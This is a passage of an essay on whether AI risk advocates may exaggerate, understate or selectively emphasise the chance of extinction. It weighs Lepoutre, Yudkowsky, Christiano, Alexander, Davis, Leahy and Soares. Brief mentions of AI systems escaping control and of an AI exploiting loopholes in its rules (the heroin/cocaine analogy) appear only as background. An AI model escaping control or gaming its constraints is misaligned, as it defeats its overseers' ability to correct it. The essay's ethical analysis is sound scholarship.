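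**Urgency** may hold, because if Hubinger is right that there is more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, there isn't much time for public education. But people who expect slow progress don't accept that deadline, so the advocate would be using one disputed claim to justify exaggerating another. In the ozone case, by contrast, instruments had already measured the damage.

Part of the subject is complex, and explaining why a capable system might resist control takes time. But "I think there's about a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone" is quick to say and as easy to follow as "AI will kill us".

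**Public ignorance** probably holds as well, since most voters have never studied the arguments. The condition of **hostile communicators** holds only partly. Some commentators dismiss every warning as marketing, but journalists have also given the warnings enormous coverage, and headlines reported Hubinger's estimate with the number roughly intact. Since a fairly honest estimate has already reached the public, an advocate can hardly claim that only a lie will.

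"AI will kill us" does worst on **the benefit to the audience's understanding**. A listener who thinks the chance of extinction is zero is 10 percentage points below the advocate's own estimate. If he believes her, he moves to nearly 100%, about 90 points above it. He ends up closer to her estimate than he started only if he discounts her claim enough to settle below 20%. She might hope that he does, since people expect campaigners to exaggerate, but she can't know how much each listener will discount. He may also learn some truths, such as that nobody has a plan for controlling superintelligence, but she could have told him those honestly.

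"Scientists agree" has a different weakness, which is that it hides a major disagreement. Lepoutre's panel hides only an outlier, and its members agree on the main point. But the researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2024 survey split almost evenly over whether the chance of extinction or a similar disaster is at least 10%, and that division is the most important fact about expert opinion. John denies that scientists have a basic duty of honesty, but his rule against wishful speaking still counts against her, because she would be presenting a poorly established claim as settled in order to change policy.

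**Whose values the message serves** matters because Lepoutre mainly defends educators. He says they should judge what is urgent by the audience's concerns, while scientists who act as advocates often promote their own goals. An advocate can rightly reply that her listeners don't want to die either, but they disagree about how much they would give up to reduce the risk. If she exaggerates the risk to win their support for a halt that requires large sacrifices, she replaces their judgement about what the halt is worth with her own.

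Lepoutre doesn't rule out advocacy altogether. He notes that some of it works by informing people, which makes it easier to justify. His earlier paper, *Mobilizing falsehoods* (2024), went further and defended some falsehoods told by campaigners for just causes, even some that deceive. It opens with Frederick Douglass's speech of July 1852, which praised America's founders as men who would not settle for slavery. Douglass knew that most of them had owned slaves, but he wanted to shame his listeners by comparison. Lepoutre defends only falsehoods that don't vilify opponents, that do more moral good than harm, and without which campaigners would be less effective. Anderson and Gardner (2024), in *At the Cost of Momentum*, argue instead for activism grounded in truth, even when nuance slows a movement down.

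Douglass's example doesn't transfer well to AI. His listeners could see that slavery was wrong without believing anything false about the founders. The false history encouraged them to support a cause that was just anyway. But whether the benefits of halting AI development outweigh the harms depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. An advocate who lies about that probability falsifies the main evidence for her cause, so her listeners can't judge whether it is a good one.

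**Outside accountability** is missing because no public body compares what AI advocates say with what they believe. Fact-checkers can compare a statistic with its source, as they did with Harris's "half of AI researchers", but they can't see an advocate's private estimate.

Director's exception for extinction isn't enough to justify the lie. It lowers the confidence she needs that the lie will work, but she would still have to show that lying works substantially better than honesty and does enough good overall. The exception also gives the most permission to lie to whoever is most certain of doom. If that person is mistaken, the public gets lies on top of a mistaken forecast.

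### What would have to change

Better evidence could bring some AI warnings closer to Lepoutre's examples. Suppose repeated experiments showed that systems above a certain level of capability escape control, and nearly all specialists gave similar estimates of the danger. Saying that "scientists agree" would then leave out a few outliers instead of half the field. The falsehood would also have to concern a detail that no serious decision depends on, as when the thinning of the ozone layer is called a hole, and this would rule out falsehoods about the probability of extinction.

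The advocate would also have to show that an accurate message fails. She could test this by giving an accurate message to one group of ordinary people and the false one to another, then comparing how well each group understands the risk. If the group given the accurate message understands the risk just as well, she has no excuse for the falsehood.

Someone independent would then have to check her work. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could compare her confidential estimate with her public message and publish its objections if the two differed without good reason. It would need the power to do this even when the publicity hurt a cause its members supported.

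Such a panel might satisfy Bok, because the public could debate and approve the arrangement in advance. But announcing it would weaken the warnings about AI, because people who know that some are deliberately false would have a reason to pay less attention to all of them, including the true ones. Some other deceptions can work better when everyone knows about them. For example, drivers slow down when they know that some police cars are unmarked.

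## Why the rationalist community rejects noble lies

Rationalists, a community centred on the website LessWrong whose members try to reason more accurately, were behind much early AI risk advocacy, and their norms shaped how later advocates argue about honesty. They would probably refuse to join a scheme of approved deception, even if a citizens' panel supervised it carefully.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, set out several of the community's arguments against lying. He and others in the community seldom claim that lying is wrong in itself. They mostly judge acts by their consequences, as Sidgwick did, but they conclude that an advocate should hardly ever lie, while Sidgwick thought some good lies should stay secret.

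### Lies that need more lies

Facts are connected, so a false claim conflicts with true ones that the liar may not know about. *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a man who falsely says he was on a business trip. When asked what it was about, he invents secret negotiations with a client. His questioner wants to ring the man's boss to thank him, so the liar has to say that the boss is out of the office.

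*Dark Side Epistemology* (2008) argues further that lies about particular facts spread to general laws and finally to the rules of reasoning. Someone who denies that humans evolved has to explain away many facts about the human body. It is easier to misdescribe the theory of evolution, and then what scientists mean by a "theory".

The same thing could happen to the invented advocate with a 10% credence. She tells a reporter that AI will kill us, and he asks why she said "one in ten" on a podcast last year. She says that new evidence changed her mind. When he asks what it was, she exaggerates the result of a minor experiment. A researcher points out that the experiment doesn't support her claim, and she replies that nobody should demand proof in an emergency, which attacks the standards of evidence that her honest warnings rely on.

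It is unclear how often lies are discovered. Yudkowsky admits that many liars are never caught, and claims only that honesty or silence carries less hidden risk than a lie. His own example shows how hard that risk is to judge. He had assumed that a geologist would know if someone lied about finding a driveway pebble on a beach, until a geologist told him that most driveway pebbles come from beaches. He took this as proof that outsiders can't tell which lies are safe, but it also means that the lie about the pebble would have worked.

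A lie about an advocate's own credence may be harder to detect than most lies, because nobody can inspect her mind directly. But it can still conflict with her old interviews, her messages to colleagues and the way she plans her own life.

### Why the liar is a poor judge

Even if some lies would do good, the person tempted to tell one may be bad at recognising them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, says that people run on "corrupted hardware". He argues that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. If so, the feeling that breaking a rule would help everyone is weak evidence that it would. He therefore recommends a rule that sounds contradictory, which is that for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

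Some invented numbers show why the rule can make sense. Suppose an advocate meets 100 occasions on which a lie seems justified, and she is right about only 10 of them. Each justified lie does 5 units of good, and each mistaken one does 1 unit of harm. If she lies every time, the total is negative:

10 × 5 − 90 × 1 = −40

She would do better never to lie, although ten of the lies would have helped, because she can't tell which ten they are.

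Yudkowsky supports his claim with a story about evolution and doesn't count how often such lies go wrong, so the real proportion could be higher or lower than one in ten. But the temptation to exaggerate AI risk fits his description. An alarming claim brings an advocate attention, donations and invitations, which give her reasons unrelated to public safety to find it justified.

An advocate who lies about AI risk may also be wrong about the policy she is lying for. If voters would reject a halt to AI development after hearing her true estimate of the risk, they may be foolish, or they may have noticed a drawback she missed. If her lie persuades them, she won't hear their objection and can't learn from it.

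### Being believed when it matters

In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) describes a procedure for deciding when to be honest. He compares the consequences of his options and picks the best, but when he imagines choosing an option, he pretends that everyone will then know he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is tempted to reveal a friend's secret, he considers the harm that would follow if the friend had known in advance that he would reveal it and so had never told him.

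Under this procedure, an advocate considering saying "AI will kill us" has to imagine that every reporter already knows she exaggerates when she thinks the cause is good enough. They would discount what she says, so the lie would gain her little. She would also be unable to convince them when the danger really was close to certain. Yudkowsky has also argued elsewhere that if people can guess you would lie when the fate of the world is at stake, they will stop listening to you at exactly that moment.

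In reality reporters don't know this about her, so why should she pretend that they do? Christiano answers that people judge one another by reputation, by past dealings with similar people and by their sense of someone's character, and that all of these depend partly on how the person really behaves. He also thinks that a low chance of getting caught is less protection than it seems. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of noticing one kind of bad behaviour by Bob and only a 5% chance of noticing another. If she reacts ten times as strongly to the second kind, the expected penalty is the same:

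0.5 × 1 = 0.05 × 10

He gives three reasons why she might. A rarer punishment has to be harsher to deter anyone, she has seen fewer such cases and so learns more from each, and people think what someone does when nobody is looking reveals their real character. The tenfold figure is a rough guess, but the last reason is plausible for a lie about a private credence, which listeners have almost no other way to detect.

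Christiano doesn't promise complete honesty. He says he will probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret. One critic replied to his essay that people trust those who follow ordinary standards, including the custom of telling a friend "I'll be there for you whatever happens" when everybody knows there are exceptions. Christiano answered that saying this is straightforward as long as you mean what people will understand you to mean. His standard is therefore close to gist accuracy and would let an advocate round off a number but not inflate it.

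### Opponents who copy the tactic

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014) in reply to an activist he calls Andrew Cord, who had mocked the rationalists for debating their enemies with statistics. Cord thought politics was a war and his side should use whatever weapons worked. Alexander replied that, by that reasoning, he could spread malicious lies about Cord, since he considered Cord's tactics harmful to society, and Cord would have no grounds to complain.

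Alexander compares lying to religious war. Catholics who kill Protestants give Protestants a reason to kill Catholics, and both are better off with a truce. A truce that says "no killing, except of people who really deserve it" would soon collapse, because each side would apply the exception to the other. He thinks an agreement not to lie fails in the same way once anyone claims an exception for a good cause. Director similarly argues that people should allow only the official lies they would accept from their political enemies.

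Cord's best reply was that his own tactics don't affect his enemies' tactics. No court enforces a truce on lying, and an AI company's lobbyist is unlikely to become more honest because a campaigner did. Alexander answers that people can seek out others who argue honestly and shut out those who don't, which rewards honesty within the group. He also thinks the norm against lying already restrains politicians somewhat, since they usually stretch a real statistic rather than invent one.

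The first answer is stronger, but it only protects a group willing to exclude its own liars. Alexander worries less about creationists than about a community member who presents false statistics, because his readers already ignore creationists but would believe one of their own. By the same reasoning, AI safety campaigners should be quicker to correct exaggerations by allies than by opponents.

### Honesty about when you would lie

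Yudkowsky makes a habit of never saying anything literally false, a rule he calls the wizard's code after a passage in an Ursula Le Guin novel. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018) he explains why he doesn't urge it on others. It requires quick wits, since you can't answer "How are you?" with "Fine" on a bad day. It also has exceptions, such as lying to the Gestapo about Jews hidden in his attic.

Refusing to answer doesn't solve the problem. If someone says "I can't confirm or deny that" only when she has a secret, she gives the secret away, so she also has to say it when she has nothing to hide. That works for a navy that never reveals which submarines carry nuclear weapons, but not for a person whose friends ask what she did last night.

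He therefore proposes a two-part rule, which is to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and to tell the truth if someone asks when you would lie. He stresses that the second part doesn't excuse anything the first forbids. Someone who follows the rule should be willing to defend each of her exceptions in public. A sample answer in Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty* is that he might state outright falsehoods to free a friend whom a corrupt government had unjustly imprisoned.

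Suppose a journalist asks an advocate for her estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. An unusually honest person wouldn't lie, so she could either say "about one in ten, and it's a guess" or say that she never gives numbers. The refusal is honest only if she sticks to it. If she says 10% in one interview and declines to answer in the next, after her estimate has fallen to 3%, she is using the refusal to let people keep believing the old number.

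The journalist then asks whether she would ever overstate her estimate if she thought it would save lives. Under the second part of the rule, she has to answer truthfully. If she says no, and she is known to keep to the code, he has more reason to trust the 10%. If she says yes, he will discount the 10% and every figure she gives him afterwards, so a policy of exaggerating for the cause stops working as soon as somebody asks about it.

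An advocate who refuses to lie may still keep secrets. Suppose a friend at an AI company has told her in confidence about an alarming test. If a journalist asks whether she would lie about having seen unpublished results from that company, he is using a question about her honesty to find out what she knows. Yudkowsky says that people shouldn't ask such questions, and that the person asked can decline or answer a more general version. She could say that she never discusses what people tell her in confidence but would not invent or deny a test result. She should give the same answer even when nobody has told her anything, so that it doesn't reveal whether she has a secret.

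Few journalists will ask any of this, and a voter watching the interview can't, so only the first part of the rule protects most listeners. Yudkowsky also fears that the idea is too subtle to spread. People treat "never lie" as a serious rule partly because nobody mentions the exceptions, and some who hear about meta-honesty may conclude they can lie freely as long as they would admit to it.

### Whether a large enough stake defeats the argument

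The conclusion of an argument from consequences can change when the stakes are as high as human extinction. Yudkowsky accepts this in principle. He says his rule against letting ends justify means is "all still ultimately consequentialism", and he wouldn't apply it to minds whose estimates were free of human bias.

The earlier calculation shows the difficulty. If the ten justified lies each do 50 units of good instead of 5, because they help to prevent extinction, lying every time comes out far ahead:

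10 × 50 − 90 × 1 = 410

But this assumes that a mistaken lie does no more harm than before. An advocate whom a newspaper catches exaggerating may cause governments to ignore a later, accurate warning. A public frightened by her lie may also back a bad policy, such as a halt in one country that hands the lead to a more reckless one. If each mistaken lie does 10 units of harm, the total is negative again:

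10 × 50 − 90 × 10 = −400

If one lie in ten is justified, lying does more good than harm only if a justified lie does more than nine times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. Higher stakes don't guarantee this, because they can increase both the good and the harm. Counting only the good is what critics call naive consequentialism. *naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* illustrates the term with a doctor who kills one patient to give her organs to two others, forgetting that people would then fear hospitals.

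This reply explains why someone can lie to the Gestapo and still refuse to lie to voters, though it doesn't prove that no lie about AI could ever be justified. The person hiding fugitives knows they are in the attic and knows what will happen if she tells the truth. She wants nothing from the officer except that he leave. The AI risk advocate is guessing about both the danger and the effect of the lie, and she needs the same voters and legislators to believe her again next year.

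Christiano later doubted that consequences were the whole explanation. Six years after his essay, he commented that he still broadly endorsed it but thought his attempt to derive all such norms from consequences had involved some motivated reasoning. An advocate who also thinks that deceiving people wrongs them has a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on calculating the consequences.

### Davis's objection to rules against literal lies

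Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong writer, thinks Yudkowsky worries about the wrong problem. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, Davis (2019) points out that people rarely need to lie outright, because language offers so many other ways to mislead. He draws an analogy from AI alignment, in which an AI forbidden to make people happy by giving them heroin may give them cocaine instead, the nearest option its programmers forgot to forbid. Likewise, a person who wants to deceive but won't lie will find the nearest permitted deception.

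Davis takes his example from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. A government body called the State Science Institute wants to discredit a new alloy because private industry, not the Institute's own metallurgists, invented it. Davis imagines an idealistic young scientist who has to draft a statement against the alloy, although it has passed every test. The scientist makes sure each sentence is literally true, writing that a sudden crack "may" appear after heavy use and that nobody can "entirely" discount some unknown molecular reaction. The public concludes from the statement that the metal is unsafe.

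Either side in the AI debate could mislead people with a true statement. A campaigner can truthfully say "we cannot rule out that the next model will kill us" while believing the chance is one in ten million. A company that has run no safety tests can truthfully say "no test has ever shown our model to be dangerous".

Yudkowsky thinks that asking "is this literally true?" of every sentence trains people to notice their own half-truths. Davis suspects that under enough pressure it trains them to mislead skilfully while feeling honest. Neither offers evidence about which effect is more common. But Davis points out that the question can mean "is there some reading on which this is true?", which is easy to satisfy, or "is this true as the audience will understand it?", which is much closer to what listeners need.

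Listeners may not share the preference for silence over lies. Yudkowsky cites seven psychology experiments, with 3,883 participants, on lies meant to help the listener. Speakers often thought that leaving something out was more ethical than telling such a lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. He admits that his own code of honesty might do more for his conscience than for anyone else.

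Davis's objection works against the wizard's code, but the other arguments hold up fairly well. Yudkowsky's summary of meta-honesty asks people to be open about when they would "lie or mislead", though most of his examples are about lying. Christiano says that an ally bound only by the literal content of his word is barely more useful than one with no scruples. Corrupted judgement is as much a problem for someone choosing a misleading truth as for someone choosing a lie. Davis grants that a ban on literal lies has some use, since an enemy who can't invent things can do less damage. He also says he has no better theory.

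### Whether the community follows its own norm

The rationalists and their allies have accused one another of dishonesty for years. In 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin wrote that effective altruism, an overlapping movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, had a "lying problem". She warned that if the movement even hinted that the ends justify the means, it could become corrupt and lose its legitimacy. Her criticism concerned effective altruism in general, so it applies only indirectly to warnings about AI.

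In a dispute on LessWrong, one user complained that another had proposed that "we" should say artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) is near, whether or not it is. The accused user replied that this misrepresented him. He wouldn't say AGI is near if it could not possibly be, but if an advocate can convey only one short message without nuance, he thought "AGI is near" was the better one. Someone suggested that "We don't know if AGI is near, but it could be" was short enough. He answered that the public would reduce this to "we don't know" and do nothing. Another participant agreed that the sentence was too subtle for the general public, but saw this as a drawback of mass advocacy and a reason not to take it up lightly.

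The accused user was right that the first description of his view was unfair, and he may be right about how people simplify a message. But his own version, "AGI is near", still tells listeners something he doesn't claim to know. "AGI could be near" is only one word longer, and he could have tested whether people hear it as "we don't know" before giving up on it.

In November 2025, a larger argument began on LessWrong after someone wrote that they were proud of the AI safety community as long as it kept its high standards of integrity. One commenter objected that the community didn't have particularly much integrity. When asked to compare it with nine other groups, including political parties, university departments and religions, he guessed that people were more likely to meet someone actively trying to deceive them in the AI safety community than in almost any of the others. He thought only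 the US military and the companies building AGI deserved more suspicion. He also estimated that about half of the community works for AI companies.

A second commenter called this a wild claim, since politicians are famous for lying. The first replied that members of other groups say plenty of false things but rarely plan in detail how to change what people believe. Another participant, with ten years in the community, said he had never seen such planning. The organisation he works for explains AI to policymakers and tests its explanations on volunteers, but he said it is strict about stating what its staff really believe, including their doubts. The first commenter answered that this was roughly the kind of planning he meant, and that most people drop the part about honesty.

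The first commenter's main examples were Leverage Research, a group with ties to the community, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. A US jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. The participant with ten years' experience objected that these were extreme cases and couldn't show that deception was routine. The first commenter agreed that he hadn't established how representative they were.

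Given that concession, his ranking is one insider's impression. Nobody in the exchange had counted deceptions in any of the groups, and people are likely to notice more deceptions in the community they know best. He also failed to distinguish testing a message from using it to deceive. A careful advocate should test a message on volunteers to see whether they understand it. The testing becomes part of a deception only if she keeps the most effective version after learning that it leaves them with a false belief.

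Another commenter thought that some people in AI safety plan to mislead, but that more of them deceive themselves, because they notice that a claim is useful and then stop questioning it. The first commenter agreed that this happens a lot, but thought that deliberate deception set the community apart. Meta-honesty doesn't help with people who have talked themselves into a claim, because they will truthfully say that they would never exaggerate.

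## Hiding stronger fears in order to seem moderate

An advocate can also deceive people by sounding less worried than she is. Suppose she puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, and a legislator would back a halt to AI development if he thought the chance was above 5%. She wants to seem sensible, so she talks about "tail risks", and he comes away thinking the chance is 1%. He opposes the halt, although he would have backed it if he had known what she believed. Her understatement distorted his decision as much as an exaggeration could have.

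Understatement is also harder to catch than an inflated statistic, because "there are some tail risks" is true whether the speaker puts the probability at 1% or 10%.

### The charge that silence is lying

In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour published the post *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that too many of the safety researchers, investors and politicians with whom they had discussed pausing AI had described the same approach. These people thought stopping AGI would be great but infeasible, so they would push for something feasible. They feared that asking for more would put them outside the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice without seeming extreme, so they would be tactical in what they said while avoiding outright lies.

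The main example was the responsible scaling policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes this as a document stating which capabilities an AI developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. Leahy and Gabe believed that many supporters of these policies privately wanted AGI development to stop. The supporters praised the policies much more loudly than they voiced that wish, so outsiders kept telling Leahy and Gabe that most of the field saw an acceptable way to continue development.

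Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. Many people in AI safety believe that a saner world would already have stopped AGI progress, and that there is more than a 10% chance everyone dies if it continues.
2. They don't say so in public, and they promote milder policies instead.
3. This predictably gives the public false beliefs about what they think and what should be done.
4. Hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying.
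5. Lying in public about grave matters is wrong unless you have a much better reason than gaining influence.
6. These people have no better reason.

Leahy and Gabe conclude that such people are doing wrong and should say what they believe. They add that the silence is bad strategy, because everyone who stays quiet makes it harder for the next person to speak. If ten advisers all want a halt, but each will say so only after three others have, none of them speaks and the minister they advise concludes that nobody wants one.

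### Which premises the replies damage

The post called Christiano's silence the loudest. He replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views, and linked to a piece he had written the week before because several people had asked for one. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) says the safest action "in an ideal world" would be to pause immediately. He still backed scaling policies because he thought very good ones could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, while a lasting global pause seemed politically unlikely. He also said a tenfold cut would still leave a lot of risk. METR, then part of Christiano's organisation, had also written that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

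So the second premise seems false of Christiano, whose estimates of the danger were public and were even quoted on a campaign truck in London. The third premise is more plausible. A commenter on his piece thought the public would hear "responsible scaling policy" as a promise that pushing ahead was as safe as it could be. Christiano also worried that the name could give "a false sense of security". A careful post on a specialist website doesn't correct that impression for legislators who never read it.

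Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had also been asked to say whether he favoured a pause. He responded in *We're not ready*, and disclosed there that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Other commenters denied holding the belief in the first premise. One gave a quick estimate of a 35% chance of doom, but thought that good scaling policies, if a regulator required them, could bring it below 5%. He also doubted that pausing only the training of larger models would help much, since hardware would keep improving and developers could catch up quickly afterwards. Someone with these views can promote scaling policies sincerely. This is the most damaging reply, because people can't hide a belief they don't hold, and the evidence that many held it came from private conversations. The reply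 doesn't defend the people who told Leahy and Gabe that they were being tactical.

Several replies attacked the definition of lying. One commenter takes iron supplements once a week and doesn't mention it. People predictably assume he takes none, but nobody would call his silence a lie. Alfour's follow-up, *on lies and liars*, partly answers this. He defines lying as giving "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. He allows people to lie about their private lives but wants a much higher standard when the subject is extinction. But he also accepts that someone can lie by accident in this sense, so the fifth premise no longer follows from the ordinary view that lying is wrong. Replacing "lying" with "knowingly misleading the public about a grave danger" would make the argument stronger.

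On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Leahy and Gabe also posted the essay, a commenter argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more achievable. This is right, and it shows that supporting a second-best policy isn't deceptive in itself. The commenter added that the campaigner must not misrepresent her preference for $20 elsewhere.

A colleague of Christiano's warned against accusing people of bad faith without very strong evidence. He argued that once you treat someone's words as a calculated move, you can no longer discuss whether they are true. The warning applies to the sixth premise, about motives, because Leahy and Gabe had accused people of "lying for personal gain". An adviser may keep quiet about a halt because she doesn't know which kind would help. Even then, the public may have an inaccurate picture of what she thinks.

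One more reply separates beliefs about danger from beliefs about policy. Its writer thought climate scientists had helped their cause by saying the risk was real, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it. He wanted AI researchers to be open about the risk without all having to call for a pause. Another participant answered that saying "a good enough pause would solve this" does not endorse a pause, and that a speaker can say it alongside the policy she prefers. Both have a point, because a legislator can judge policies for himself once he knows how worried his adviser is, but he also needs to know if she thinks the bill in front of him is inadequate.

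### An answer to a senator

Eli Tyre, who agreed with most of the post but not its framing, thought the usual pattern was milder than lying. People in AI policy argue for regulation because AI could help someone make bioweapons. They believe this argument, but they leave out fears that would damage their credibility. He would call it a lie if someone asked them directly about an AI takeover and their answer implied a lower risk than they privately believed.

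Another commenter cited a Senate hearing at which Senator Peters asked three witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI. According to the commenters, the first two more or less dismissed the idea. The third, Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND, called it a difficult question and said he didn't know. One reader thought Matheny was being misleading. Another noted that Peters had ended by asking how fast AI was progressing, so Matheny may have been talking about timing. A third thought he was hiding his views by avoiding the subject, but not lying.

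None of them established what Matheny privately believed, so they couldn't show that he had hidden anything. But when a witness does have serious fears, saying "I don't know" after two colleagues have dismissed the danger can sound like mild agreement. One commenter drafted an alternative in which the witness says that such forecasts are very difficult but that, after years of following the subject, his best guess is that the concerns are credible. That answer is cautious but still gives the senator information he needs.

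### Whether candour works with officials

Soares thinks hiding fears doesn't even win people the influence they hope for. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

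Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the real problem, which you can do politely. One of his examples of cowardice is telling people that AI deserves attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small", when the speaker thinks the chance is substantial. He makes a similar case in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for his book with Yudkowsky. He warns there that people notice when someone argues from an issue she considers secondary, because her arguments don't quite make sense. He adds that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop superintelligence, and that there may be no time to introduce people to the subject gradually. He says that he and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in politics.

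Their evidence is limited but has some value. It all comes from a post by Soares that also asks readers to pre-order the book. They asked seven national security professionals to endorse the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But cold emails to famous people got few replies, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. At the time of the post, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so publicly.

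The dinner shows that the other guests gained nothing by being cautious with an official who was already more frightened than they sounded. It can't show that bluntness would persuade an official who wasn't frightened, and people who find talk of extinction absurd may never come to such a dinner. One commenter thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023, though ChatGPT had already made AI famous by then.

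Soares's other main example is SB 1047, a California bill that friends of his helped draft. As he describes it, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters concluded that a milder bill might have survived. Soares noticed that politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He concluded that the warning hadn't got through, since people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He concedes that the evidence fits both his conclusion and the drafter's. He also recalls telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he says this may be hindsight.

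These stories show that some officials will listen to talk of extinction, but only experiments that vary the message can show whether candour persuades more people than caution does.

Candour also leads people with different views to say different things. A commenter who leaned towards a 25% risk said that he couldn't honestly tell officials "this is ridiculous and should stop", because some ways of stopping might make things worse. He compared saying so to Iranian leftists' confident calls for an end to the Shah's regime, made without knowing what would replace it. He would overstate his view if he copied Soares's tone, and his own candid message would be that the danger is large and that he isn't sure which kind of halt would help.

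### Recruiting people through other harms

Some campaigners recommend the tactic that Soares rejects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise starting with threats to jobs and children. They give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people:

- People defend themselves against reminders of their own death.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very fast AI progress feel unrealistic to them.
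- They find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

The researchers admit that they took these ideas from work on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

They did test messages. They repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four of 18 statements and asked which were the most and least compelling. Statements about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst overall. According to the paper's abstract, extinction came last in every demographic group, but according to the main text, it came fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The test also measured which statements people preferred, not what they did afterwards. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as political, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

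Some advocates hope that anger over a specific harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the anger might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

An organiser at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, tried something similar and changed his mind. In a comment under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he says he had expected people who joined for other reasons to become concerned about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral arguments. He got PauseAI's material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. He now wants everything the group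 does to lead with the threat of extinction. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken its safety commitments, it used signs and speeches to present extinction as a main reason to care. His experience shows that the tactic can fail, but artists who want to stop companies from copying their work may have seen little use in a general pause.

Whether the tactic works doesn't determine whether it is honest. Suppose an advocate asks parents to sign a petition for independent audits of chatbots.

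She can campaign for children's safety without deceiving anyone if she cares about it as well as about extinction. She would mislead the parents only if she told them it was her main concern.

If she **doesn't care about it but says only true things**, the answer depends on what the audits would do. If they make chatbots safer, a parent who wants that gets what he signed for, and he would probably still sign if he knew why she wrote the petition. If she designed the audits to slow down AI companies and expects them to do little for children, he wouldn't sign. She also misleads people if she thinks the harm is trivial. For example, an advocate who thinks data centres' water use is unimportant can quote an accurate number of litres, but she is still inviting listeners to believe the problem is serious when she thinks it isn't.

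She **feigns concern** if she tells the parents that she lies awake worrying about chatbots when she never thinks about them. This is a lie about herself, even if every fact in the petition is correct and the audits would work.

### What an advocate may leave unsaid

No one has to tell every audience everything they believe. A column about fraud, for example, doesn't need to mention extinction. An adviser may also keep quiet about a fear she hasn't thought through, because officials might give it more weight than it deserves.

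Coalitions need even less disclosure, because their members only have to share an aim. A union that fears for jobs, a church that worries about children and a researcher who fears extinction can all support the same audit law, and nobody expects them to agree on why. If each had to state its deepest reason at every meeting, they would spend the time arguing about the reasons. Soares allows for this too, since one of the polite replies he suggests giving a sceptical senator ends with an offer to work together wherever their interests overlap.

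This defence covers an adviser who helps to draft the audit law, but only until someone asks what worries her most. It doesn't cover her if she says the law would make AI safe when she doesn't believe it, or if she knowingly lets officials count her among the experts who aren't worried. In each case she can be honest in one sentence, such as "I support this bill, but it won't deal with my biggest fear, which is that we lose control of AI." That might lose the bill a vote, but staying quiet also carries a risk. A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's post imagined an AI doing damage on the scale of the September 11 attacks, after which the experts say they saw it coming and the government asks why they never told it.

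## Emphasizing extinction while thinking it less likely than not

An advocate who stops hiding her fear of extinction may end up talking about little else. Suppose the hypothetical advocate who puts the chance of extinction at 10% gives ten interviews and describes extinction in all of them. Everything she says may be true, and she may be right that nothing else she could discuss matters as much. But a viewer who sees three of the interviews could easily conclude that she expects AI to cause extinction.

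### Three claims in one warning

A warning such as "AI could kill everyone, and governments must act now" can convey three claims at once:

- extinction is possible
- extinction is likely
- preventing extinction deserves priority over most other things

An advocate who gives extinction a 10% chance can sincerely say that it is possible and that preventing it deserves priority, while denying that it is likely. Most homeowners similarly insure against fire, though few expect one.

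Whether her emphasis also conveys that extinction is likely depends on what the audience already knows. "Could" leaves the probability open, so listeners look for a reason why she talks about extinction in every interview. She may think it will probably happen, or she may think it unlikely but so terrible that it outweighs everything else. Airline passengers easily infer the second kind of reason when the cabin crew spend several minutes on crash landings, because they know that planes rarely crash. Most people have no such knowledge about AI, so the advocate's emphasis may be their main evidence of how likely extinction is.

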